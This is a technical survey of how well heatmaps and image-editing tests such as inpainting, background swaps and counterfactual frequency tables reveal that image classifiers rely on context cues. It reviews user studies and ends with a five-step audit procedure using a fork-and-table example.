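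### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

To study how people interpret such maps, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues.

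Some participants saw heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over many noisy copies of an image. Others saw results from the concept test TCAV, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Unaffected network, not told | Unaffected network, told | Shortcut network, not told | Shortcut network, told |
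|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group that was unaware of the possible cues clearly rejected the shortcut network. Heatmaps made people more hesitant, with a median rating of 3 compared with 4 for predictions only, but 3 is the middle of the scale. Telling people about the cues did not change the median for heatmaps. Only people who knew about the cues and had TCAV's results rated the shortcut network below 3.

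A one-point difference between these medians may mean little, because people who knew about the cues but saw only predictions rated the shortcut network higher than the unaffected one.

Some of these findings should hold for class activation maps. As with the sheep whose red square was missing, no method can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. A CAM might highlight a blurred background better than a pixel-level map would, because the background is large. But the viewer would probably conclude that the classifier uses the scenery rather than the blur.

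The rate of false alarms is less likely to hold for Grad-CAM, because it depends on the method, and Grad-CAM produced comparatively few in Yang and Kim's test with pasted dogs. Participants might also have done better with Grad-CAM's broad patches than with SmoothGrad's grainy maps, at least for cues the size of a table.

### Information that people may not see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps can contain information about an unknown shortcut even if people cannot see it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, the detector, which predicts from a heatmap whether the network it explains relies on a shortcut. They measure how much the heatmaps reveal by the detector's accuracy, where 0.5 is the accuracy of guessing.

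For each of three cues, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it to recognise simple shapes. The detector learned from the heatmaps of 70 networks of each kind, and they tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The heatmaps came from Integrated Gradients, another pixel-level method. On dSprites, a collection of plain two-dimensional shapes, the detector's accuracy was:

| Cue | All images | Cue's class, cue missing | Other classes, cue missing |
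|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Vertical stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

On 3dshapes, a dataset of computer-generated objects in a simple scene, accuracy was at least 0.98 for every cue, even on images that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the class activation maps that would reveal the shortcut to a person, but this is their judgement and they did not test it with participants.

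The detector was trained on 140 networks already known to have or lack a shortcut. All of them had been trained for the same task, and those with a shortcut had been trained with the same cue. An auditor has only one network and no such examples. The result therefore shows that this cue affects the maps, but not that anyone could recognise the effect of a cue they had never studied. The detector may also have picked up some other effect of training on altered images.

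Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues. They constructed ideal heatmaps, which highlight the cue for shortcut networks and the shape for unaffected ones, and replaced them with pure noise for comparison. The known-cue measure fell only from 1.00 to 0.97, although the noise contained no information. The detector's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.51, which is practically chance. (Even ideal maps don't allow perfect accuracy, because they look the same for both kinds of network when the cue is missing and the image belongs to another class.)

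The near-perfect score for noise probably depends on how the maps were scaled. SSIM includes a constant that keeps the calculation stable when patches vary little. If the values in both maps are small compared with this constant, the score is close to 1 whatever the maps show. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a score of almost zero for two random images. Their numbers therefore still have some value despite the criticism, but a similarity score means little without a baseline from maps known to be uninformative.

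### Learning to predict a classifier's answers

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that people can find a context shortcut with Grad-CAM. Its experiments, with 1,150 online participants, tested whether heatmaps help people predict classifiers' answers. One classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.

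In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so someone who always named the right animal would score 50%.

| Percentage of answers predicted correctly | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
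|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 55.7 | 66.2 | 62.9 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 53.3 | 61.0 | 61.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7 | 75.3 | 78.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6 | 85.7 | 84.1 |

Of the six methods tested, Grad-CAM helped people the most, with an advantage over no heatmap of about 20 percentage points in each session. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because each group had only about 30 people, but the difference was highly significant. The unrelated heatmaps, which highlighted whatever was visually conspicuous, did not help, so the benefit cannot come just from looking at the images more carefully.

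This is a much better result than SmoothGrad's in the study of dog classifiers, but the task was easier. The cue filled much of the picture, there were only two classes, and people were asked to work out what made the classifier choose one or the other. People who failed a practice session on using heatmaps could not take part. Participants also saw far more errors than an auditor of an accurate classifier would, and an error such as a husky on snow labelled "wolf" is a strong hint in itself.

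In another experiment, participants had to predict whether a ResNet-50 would call an animal a kit fox or a red fox. None of the heatmap methods helped. In the second session, people with Grad-CAM predicted 52.5% of the answers correctly and people without heatmaps 62.2%, though the differences between methods were not significant overall.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what the classifier uses there. Someone who knows that it uses the ears, for instance, still doesn't know whether pointed ears mean "kit fox" or "red fox". To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted patches of the two classes looked. With Grad-CAM, the similarity score was 0.24 for huskies and wolves but 0.38 for the foxes. Across methods and tasks, heatmaps helped less when the patches looked more alike.

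People can recognise a table under a fork at a glance, which makes it more like the snow than the foxes' ears. But if a classifier used the table to tell forks from spoons, perhaps because the forks in its training images lay on darker wood, a map that highlighted the table would not show which feature of the wood mattered.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

Other studies asked people to use heatmaps to judge whether a classifier's answer was right. This differs from finding a shortcut, because a classifier that relies on tables to recognize forks will often be right. The results still matter for audits, since they show how readily people accept a heatmap as a good reason for an answer.

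In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants, on Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. In one task, people saw an image and a Grad-CAM map for the classifier's answer, but not the name of the class, and said whether they believed the answer was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones for bird species, and 70.8% and 55.2% for ImageNet.

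Bayes' rule shows how little such a judgement is worth. When someone finds a bird map convincing, the odds that the answer is correct should rise by a factor of

$$\frac{0.724}{0.672}\approx 1.08.$$

If 80% of the answers were correct, a favourable judgement would raise the probability that an answer is correct only to about 81%. For the ImageNet maps, it would multiply the odds by 1.28 and raise the probability to about 84%.

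In a second task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four unnamed classes and chose the one they thought was correct, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The maps helped mainly when the classifier was right. For birds, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. For ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants saw an image with the classifier's label and confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. The images showed ImageNet objects or dog breeds, and some had been altered to fool the classifier.

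| Help in addition to the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map of the most conspicuous object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made practically no difference. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighted by how often easy and hard cases occur, people with heatmaps did about two to four percentage points better than people without them. This was also true of the map made without the classifier, so the benefit may have come from pointing out the object rather than from explaining the answer. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right in 68% of their decisions, compared with 77% for the six who used similar training images.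 This suggests that expertise does not solve the problem, though the groups were very small.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that they sometimes helped, but often had no effect or did harm. Benefits were more common when people had to understand the classifier than when they had to label the image. In tasks about the classifier, the benefits usually appeared only when its answer was wrong. This is mildly encouraging for audits, because the husky experiment was also a task about the classifier. The choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect across the studies.

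### Recent studies of doctors and preferences

Studies with doctors show similar variation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI but had a less clear effect on their decisions.

Some individual results are positive. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, from 2025, compared how accurately 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma when they saw only AI predictions and when they also saw explanations. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, a small effect, and 34 dermatologists improved while 20 got worse. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, from 2026, three radiologists examined 912 images,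 first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but part of the gain may come from seeing each scan again, since they always saw the maps second. A map that highlights a tumour can also help a radiologist without revealing anything about shortcuts.

Some recent evaluations would penalise a map for exposing a shortcut. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 participants a heatmap and the image with only the highlighted region visible, then asked them to name the object. If a fork classifier relied on the table, a correct map would reveal only the table, so people would fail to name the fork and the map would score worse than one that wrongly highlighted the fork.

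*AIM* (2025) asked 107 people to choose between Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network and from one trained to concentrate on relevant features. They made 2,675 choices and clearly preferred the second network's maps. Their preference shows that they liked where the highlighting fell, but it doesn't show that the network had stopped using context.

### Two ways to misread a map

One error is to conclude that the classifier ignores the context because the map highlights the object. A map that is bright over the fork can suggest that the classifier uses the fork, but the classifier may use the table too, and the map may hide the table's contribution or show it over the fork.

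This error is tempting because people hope to see a well-placed map. *Deep learning-based multiclass classification for the diagnosis of hand arthritis*, from September 2026, reports maps that generally highlight the relevant joints. It treats them as support for the classifier's plausibility, not as proof of how the classifier reaches its diagnoses. That caution is justified because a classifier could use both the joints and a difference between the hospitals' scanners.

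The user studies give only indirect evidence of how common the error is. Kim and colleagues found almost no relation between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident people were in the answer. But people in that task did not know the class name, so they may not have known which object the map should highlight. In the four-map task, people did slightly worse when they were told the correct class. Kim and colleagues suggest that knowing the name may have led people to favour maps that located the object well, even when those maps belonged to wrong answers.

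The opposite error is to invent a reason for any highlighted region. Suppose the map for "fork" is bright over an empty part of the table. A viewer might say that the classifier uses tables, wood grain, straight edges, warm colours or the fork's shadow. The map is equally consistent with all of these explanations. If it had been bright over the wall instead, the viewer could have said that the classifier recognises dining rooms.

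*AttributionLab* (2023) describes the underlying problem as confirmation bias, where people judge a map by whether it highlights what they would use. Because of the same bias, an auditor who expects a shortcut can mistake a stray bright spot for evidence of it. The high false-alarm scores for the hospital tag show that this is a real risk, since a map can highlight a conspicuous tag that the network does not use.

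An auditor can guard against inventing explanations by using each one to predict what other maps will show. If the classifier uses wood grain, its maps for forks on metal tables should be dark over the table, but if it uses tables of any kind, they should stay bright there. It is best to write down the prediction before looking at the new maps, because a viewer who has already seen them can easily adjust the explanation to fit. Counting the objects under highlighted regions also helps, because it may reveal an object the auditor had not suspected, though it would miss a shortcut that is not an object, such as blur.

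Another safeguard is to mix in decoy maps, much as Colin and colleagues gave one group maps unrelated to the classifier. The auditor could explain each map without knowing whether it came from the real classifier or from a network trained on shuffled labels. If the explanations of the decoys are just as convincing, a convincing explanation of the real classifier's maps is no evidence that it uses a shortcut.

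## Removing the context to check what the map suggests

When a map for "fork" is bright over the table, an auditor can test whether the classifier relies on tables by running it on photographs of forks without tables. These photographs need no editing, but they may differ from other fork photographs in more than the missing table. The auditor can also edit the table out of a photograph. This keeps the rest of the scene the same, but the edit itself can affect the classifier's output.

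### Comparing photographs with and without the context

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, compared collected photographs. They used COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels surroundings such as snow and road. To find the categories that depend most on context, they defined a bias ratio for a category $b$ and a possible context $z$:

$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\frac{1}{|I_{b,z}|}\sum_{i\in I_{b,z}}\hat p_b(i)}{\frac{1}{|I_{b\setminus z}|}\sum_{i\in I_{b\setminus z}}\hat p_b(i)}.$$

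Here $\hat p_b(i)$ is the probability the network gives to $b$ in image $i$, $I_{b,z}$ is the set of images that contain both $b$ and $z$, and $I_{b\setminus z}$ is the set of images that contain $b$ but not $z$. Suppose a network gives "fork" an average probability of 0.72 in fork photographs with a table and 0.40 in those without one. The ratio is then 1.8. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, repeated the study at Princeton and found a similar ratio, 1.78, for forks and dining tables.

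For each category, Singh and colleagues picked the context with the highest ratio among those that appeared in at least 20% of the category's images. They then kept the 20 categories with the highest ratios. Skis, whose context was a person, are an extreme case. Kim and colleagues' corrected count is 2,180 training photographs of skis with a person and 29 without.

The ratio is unreliable when few photographs lack the context. For baseball gloves and people, Singh and colleagues report a ratio of 339, while Kim and colleagues got 31 from their own network. Only 19 training photographs show a glove without a person, and both teams computed the ratio on a fifth of the training set, so the denominator probably comes from about four photographs.

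Singh and colleagues measured performance by average precision. For each category, they ranked the test images from highest to lowest score. At each image that contained the category, they calculated the share of images up to and including that one that contained it, then averaged these shares. The mean over the 20 categories was 66.2% for images with the context and 24.5% for images without it.

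Part of this difference comes from the measure, average precision, which depends on how many photographs are in each group. The test set has 984 photographs of skis with a person, 9 without a person, and 39,511 photographs without skis. Suppose 40 of the photographs without skis score higher than every photograph with skis, and the rest score lower. The network would then recognise skis equally well with and without a person, but its average precision would be 87% for the 984 photographs and 11% for the 9, because the same 40 false alarms far outnumber the 9. The actual figures for skis were 91.5% and 2.8%, so much of that difference could be due to the number of photographs in each group.

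Cups give better evidence, because the test set has 1,449 photographs of cups with a dining table and 1,514 without. The network's average precision still fell from 68.1% on cups with a table to 33.0% on cups without one, and Kim and colleagues found a similar drop.

The missing table may not be the cause. Singh and colleagues point out that photographs of skateboards with riders tend to share a viewpoint, while skateboards without riders appear from more varied angles. Photographs of forks with and without tables may differ in a similar way. For example, a network could ignore tables and give "fork" a probability of 0.8 in close-ups and 0.3 when the fork is small. If 84% of the photographs with tables are close-ups, but only 20% of those without tables are, the averages are again 0.72 and 0.40. The bias ratio is then 1.8, even though removing a table from a photograph wouldn't change the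 network's prediction.

### Pushing the maps apart

Singh and colleagues also tried to make the network rely less on context by changing its maps during training. For each image that contains both a category $b$ and its context $c$, they added a penalty for overlap between the two class activation maps:

$$L_O=\sum_i\sum_{x,y}M_b^{(i)}(x,y)\,M_c^{(i)}(x,y).$$

The penalty is large when both maps are bright in the same place. A network could avoid it by moving the maps to arbitrary places, such as opposite corners, so a second term keeps them close to the maps $M^{\text{pre}}$ of a network trained in the ordinary way:

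$$L_R=\sum_i\left|M_b^{\text{pre},(i)}-M_b^{(i)}\right|+\left|M_c^{\text{pre},(i)}-M_c^{(i)}\right|.$$

Training minimises $\lambda_1L_O+\lambda_2L_R$ plus the usual classification error, where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two terms.

The other method, feature splitting, doesn't use the maps. It divides the network's final features into two halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, the method replaces the second half with its recent average and adjusts only the weights of the first half. The first half therefore has to learn what skis look like on their own, while the second can learn about skiers. The method also counts these rare images more heavily in training.

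The table shows mean average precision over the 20 categories. The last row shows, for comparison, a simple method that gives ten times the weight to errors on images without the context.

| Training | Singh and colleagues, without context | Same, with context | Kim and colleagues, without context | Same, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 66.2 | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Overlap penalty | 26.4 | 64.9 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
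| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 66.0 | 28.1 | 64.8 |
| Tenfold weight | 30.4 | 60.8 | 28.5 | 60.0 |

Kim and colleagues reached 26.9 only after strengthening the term that holds the maps in place. With the original setting, the maps shrank to small spots far from the objects, and performance without context was 24.6. It was 24.4 without the term and 23.9 with ordinary training. The penalty had thus changed the maps drastically but barely improved the network's recognition of objects out of context.

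Conversely, when Kim and colleagues looked at photographs that the network with the tuned penalty recognised and the ordinary network did not, the two networks' maps looked much alike. An auditor comparing the maps by eye would have missed the improvement.

Feature splitting best combined the two goals, but its results varied widely between categories. Five sports categories (skis, skateboards, baseball gloves, tennis rackets and sports balls) account for nearly all of the net gain without context, and the test set has at most 107 photographs of these objects without a person. For cups without a dining table, which have plenty of test images, feature splitting lowered average precision from 33.0% to 27.4%, while the overlap penalty raised it to 35.4%. This pair is the one in the study most like the fork and the table, and for it changing the maps worked better, though the gain was small.

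### Removing one object at a time

Editing a photograph avoids the problem of viewpoints because the fork stays the same. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed objects from COCO photographs and used an inpainting network to fill the holes with plausible background. They cut the objects out using COCO's outlines, which they enlarged slightly to catch the edges.

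Their test compares two edits of the same photograph. Let $I-b$ be the photograph without the target object and $I-c$ the photograph without one of the other objects. A classifier for $b$ should give a higher score to every version that still contains $b$, so they count a violation whenever

$$\min_{c\neq b}S_b(I-c)<S_b(I-b).$$

In one photograph, the classifier's score for "keyboard" was 4.67 with the keyboard removed and 1.99 with the monitors removed and the keyboard left in place. The score therefore depended more on the monitors than on the keyboard itself. Both versions contain inpainted areas, so the presence of an edit cannot explain the difference, though one edit may have been larger or clumsier than the other.

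The classifiers violated the condition in 34% of cases. The "mouse" classifier violated it in 95% of cases despite an average precision of 0.88 on ordinary photographs, so good test performance did not rule out an extreme dependence on context. The condition is strict, because a photograph with ten other objects has ten chances to violate it. The rate was 24% when Shetty and colleagues compared $S_b(I-b)$ with the average over the other edits instead of the minimum.

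They then used edited photographs in training. Adding photographs with a random object removed lowered the violation rate only from 34% to 32%. Penalising violations directly lowered it to 25%, and lowered the rate for "mouse" to 36%. But on UnRel, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual situations, adding edited photographs gave a slightly higher mean average precision (0.54) than penalising violations (0.52). Ordinary training gave 0.50. As with the overlap penalty, improving the measure targeted in training did not bring an equal improvement on real photographs that lack the usual context. A network trained on inpainted pictures may also learn to recognise the traces of inpainting.

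Shetty and colleagues argue that such traces do not explain their results. They also tested a network that labels every pixel, and found that removing an object affected only a few specific categories. Removing cars, for example, substantially changed the labelling of pavements in 22% of cases. If inpainting itself confused the network, removing any object should have had similar effects. The argument is reasonable, but large objects such as cars leave larger inpainted areas, so size could still explain some of the pattern.

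Unedited photographs support the inpainting result. The network's accuracy on pavements, measured by how well the predicted area matches the true one, was 0.67 in scenes with cars and 0.40 in scenes without. Scenes without cars may be harder for other reasons, and inpainting may have side effects, but these weaknesses have little in common, so the car is the most likely explanation when both tests give the same result.

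### Swapping the background

A background is too large to remove, but it can be replaced by cutting out the object and pasting it onto a different one. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects. They made two versions of each photograph. In one, the new background came from another photograph of the same class, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In the other, it came from a photograph of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures how much the network depends on the background matching the object's class.

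The first version controls for the damage done by cutting and pasting. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of the images with a new background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a random one. Of the 20 percentage points lost between the original photographs and the random backgrounds, 14 were lost even when the new background suited the object, so only the other 6 depend on the kind of background. This gap ranged from 6 to 14 points across all the ImageNet-trained networks tested, and from 13 to 22 points across networks trained only on the nine classes.

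Xiao and colleagues also estimate that about 35% of the photographs need their background for a correct answer. They counted photographs that a network recognised in the original but not with a random background. They did not correct for damage from the editing, so the estimate is probably too high. In the worst case, where the background was chosen to mislead the network, 87.5% of the objects could be made to produce the background's class as the answer.

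Training a network on photographs with random backgrounds raised its accuracy on such photographs by 17.3 points, and the network could hardly classify backgrounds on their own. In the two photographs shown with heatmaps, its heatmaps highlight more of the object than the ordinary network's do. In these two cases, the maps changed as one would expect for a network that relies less on the background.

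The result of a swap depends on the new background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into 1,137 scenes after removing the original object from each. They measured how unrelated an object and a scene were by comparing class weights, which are similar for classes that look alike, in ten classifiers. Across 35 models, including recent transformers and models trained on captions, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points from the most closely related scenes to the least related. Accuracy still fell when they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible seams around it.

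For a minority of scenes, mostly ones with human surroundings, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the scene. An auditor who replaced a dining table with only one other background might therefore choose one that raises accuracy. Bersch and colleagues also tested the models with objects on plain backgrounds, and accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs.

### Counting which edits change the answer

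Testing one suspected cue at a time requires a suspicion. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, edit every object in every image and count which edits change the answer. A segmentation network first divides image $i_x$ into named segments $S_x^j$. The program then edits one segment at a time and runs the classifier on the result $g(i_x,S_x^j)$. For each name $l$, the count is

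$$\text{CoF}(l)=\sum_x\sum_j\mathbf{1}\left[\text{label}(S_x^j)=l\ \text{ and }\ g(i_x,S_x^j)\neq c_x\right],$$

where $c_x$ is the original answer and the bracket counts as 1 when both conditions hold. The table resembles a count of the objects under highlighted regions, but each entry records a change in the prediction.

They applied it to the photographs of six actions that they later used for their tables of heatmap values. For climbing, 46.2% of the edits that changed the answer were to rock, followed by trees with 11.7%. The 46.2% is a share of the successful edits, so it doesn't mean that the network needs rock in 46.2% of climbing photographs. There are also many chances to edit rock because it is in most of the pictures.

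In a second experiment, Hinns and Martens put a watermark on 10% of the horse photographs in a training set of horses and zebras. Removing the watermark changed the classifier's prediction in 1.2% of all images, so it ranked below trees, grass, fences and sky. When they counted only the images in which the segmentation network had found a watermark, the figure was 24.5%, and the watermark ranked first.

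But the watermark came first by only a narrow margin. Banners scored 23.8%, rock 21.7% and sand 21.2%, though nobody had planted those. The program also edited the segments differently, inpainting the watermarks and blurring the others. Someone who didn't know about the watermark would have had four candidates with almost equal scores. Repeating the count on a network trained without watermarks would have helped to tell them apart.

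The table counts only changed answers, so it also misses edits that lower the score without changing the answer. Recording how much each edit changes the predicted class's lead over the next class would catch these without extra runs of the classifier.

### Masking the regions that a map marks

One can also hide whatever a map highlights, rather than removing a named object. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, tried this on five image collections, using networks with a planted shortcut. In one collection, of landbirds and waterbirds, 98% of the training images of each kind had the matching background.

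Besides the suspect network, the method needs a reference network trained for the same task on balanced data and an attribute network trained to recognise the suspected attribute, such as a water background. It divides each network's heatmap into a grid and ranks the cells by brightness. It then tests whether the suspect network's ranking resembles the attribute network's after subtracting the part explained by the reference network. The cells responsible for the resemblance form a shortcut map, and a similar comparison with the reference network gives a task map. Finally, the method groups images with similar pairs of maps, because an average over the whole collection could hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images.

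Achara and colleagues tested the maps by hiding an eighth of each image. For a ResNet-50 on the bird pictures, hiding the shortcut regions marked by the groups' maps raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Hiding random regions lowered it by 8.7 points, and hiding the task regions lowered it by 26.5 points. The 26.5-point drop is good evidence that the task map highlighted the bird.

The evidence about the shortcut is weaker. If the masks had removed it, the network's accuracy should have become more even across the four combinations of bird and background. Instead, the gap between the best and the worst grew by 1.7 points. The masks hid only an eighth of the picture, so plenty of water was still visible in pictures of lakes. On chest X-rays, where the attribute was the patient's sex, hiding shortcut regions narrowed the gap by 5.9 points for a ResNet-50. But hiding random regions narrowed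 it by 5.7 points on average, so the choice of region may have mattered little.

The comparison with random regions is also biased in favour of the shortcut maps. Shortcut masks had to avoid the most important task regions, while random masks only had to avoid the most important shortcut regions and could cover the bird. Hiding shortcut regions would therefore have done less damage than hiding random ones even if the shortcut map had been meaningless.

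Achara and colleagues call these tests "not conclusive" because masked images differ from anything in the training data. They also changed the network's internal features, weakening those at shortcut positions and strengthening those at task positions. With the group maps, this narrowed the gap on average for both kinds of network on all five collections, by between 0.1 and 12.8 points. The result is hard to interpret because they made both changes at once, and strengthening the bird's features could help even if the network kept using the lake. Weakening the shortcut alone was unreliable for tissue samples and skin photographs. In those collections the cue was the hospital or the source of the image, which could show in the staining, colour or resolution of the whole picture.

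Their method applies to one known attribute at a time. It could test a suspicion about tables if someone trained a network to detect them, but it would not lead an auditor to suspect tables in the first place. Achara and colleagues also warn against treating the maps as proof of a causal effect.

### What blanking, blurring and inpainting get wrong

Every edit that removes part of an image also adds something. Blanking, which covers an area with a plain colour or pattern, adds a sharp-edged shape that did not appear in the network's training images. In Karjauv's photograph of a garden spider, the mask itself seems to have produced the result that looked like reliance on context.

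What replaces the background can affect accuracy as much as removing it. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) replaced the backgrounds of photographs from PASCAL VOC. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textured ones. Both versions removed the original background, so at least 29 of the 49 points lost with textures must come from the textures themselves. Testing only with textures would have greatly overestimated the network's reliance on the original background.

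Blanking can also remove too little. A close-fitting mask still shows the object's shape, and Sehwag and colleagues note that the boxes in ImageNet miss some objects, for instance when annotators marked only some of the ants in a photograph. If a network still predicts "ant" after the marked ants are blanked out, the prediction may be based on the remaining ants.

Blurring adds no sharp edges, but it affects some materials much more than others. Hinns and Martens point out that it barely changes how snow and still water look but completely changes fur. Blurring therefore makes a network seem to rely on fur more than on snow, regardless of what it has learned. A blurred tabletop is still a large brown surface below a plate, and a network might well classify it as a table. If the score for "fork" stays the same, the auditor could wrongly conclude that tables don't affect it. A watermark may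 also remain recognisable after blurring.

Inpainting gives the most natural pictures, but its errors are harder to notice. Hinns and Martens asked an image generator to replace the water in boat photographs with grass. In one picture, it also altered the faces of the people in the boat and wrote text on the grass. Replacing rivers changed the classifier's prediction in 68.8% of cases, and replacing the sea changed it in 71.5%. The surroundings therefore matter, but these figures combine two effects, because the edit both removes the water and adds grass, which is evidence for other classes.

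Large objects are especially hard to remove by inpainting. Shetty and colleagues removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, since the generator would otherwise have had to invent most of the scene. Many dining tables cover more of the picture than that. A generator filling the space under a plate and a fork may also draw another table, which would leave the cue in place.

An auditor can adapt the control that Xiao and colleagues used for backgrounds to tables. Suppose the score for "fork" is 9 in the original photograph, 7 with a different table edited in, and 4 with a lawn in place of the table. The drop from 9 to 7 combines the effect of the editing itself with any reliance on that particular table. The further drop from 7 to 4 combines the effect of having no table with any effect of the lawn. Trying other surfaces, such as a concrete floor or a blanket, shows how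 much the lawn matters. Where a replacement is impractical, the auditor can make the same edit to an equally large area elsewhere in the picture, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of X-rays.

### An audit in five steps

These tests and the earlier methods fit together in the following order, with the fork as the example:

1. Compute class activation maps for "fork" on a few hundred photographs. Include some training images as well as new ones, and both correct answers and errors. Add contrast maps against the likeliest rivals, such as "spoon", if the classifier gives one label per image.
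2. Count which objects lie under the highlighted regions. State the threshold and the overlap rule before looking at the results.
3. Correct the counts for area, and compare them with counts that use maps from other fork photographs. Continue with tables only if they still stand out.
4. Remove the tables and record the change in the score for "fork" and in its lead over each rival. Use at least two kinds of edit, and compare each with a control edit that leaves a table in the picture. Then remove the fork and keep the table, which shows whether the table is enough to produce the label.
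5. Test the classifier on unedited photographs of forks without tables, and of tables without forks. Choose forks of similar size and viewpoint to those in the photographs with tables. Report the share of forks that the classifier finds at a fixed threshold, because average precision changes with the number of photographs.

The last step needs enough pictures, because a classifier that misses a quarter of forks photographed without tables would still find every fork in a set of nine about 8% of the time. COCO has too few photographs of some objects out of context, so the auditor may have to take new ones, which is easy for forks but hard for lung diseases.

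Steps 4 and 5 can give conflicting results. If removing the table lowers the score but the classifier does well on real forks without tables, the edit may have damaged the picture, or the classifier may use tables only when the fork is hard to see. Sorting the edited photographs by fork size would help to distinguish these explanations. If removing the table changes nothing but the classifier fails on real forks without tables, the edit may have left enough of the table to recognise. The failures may also come from the lighting, the angle, or the absence of another object that usually accompanies tables, such as chairs or plates. The auditor can check whether either ranked high in the counts from step 3.
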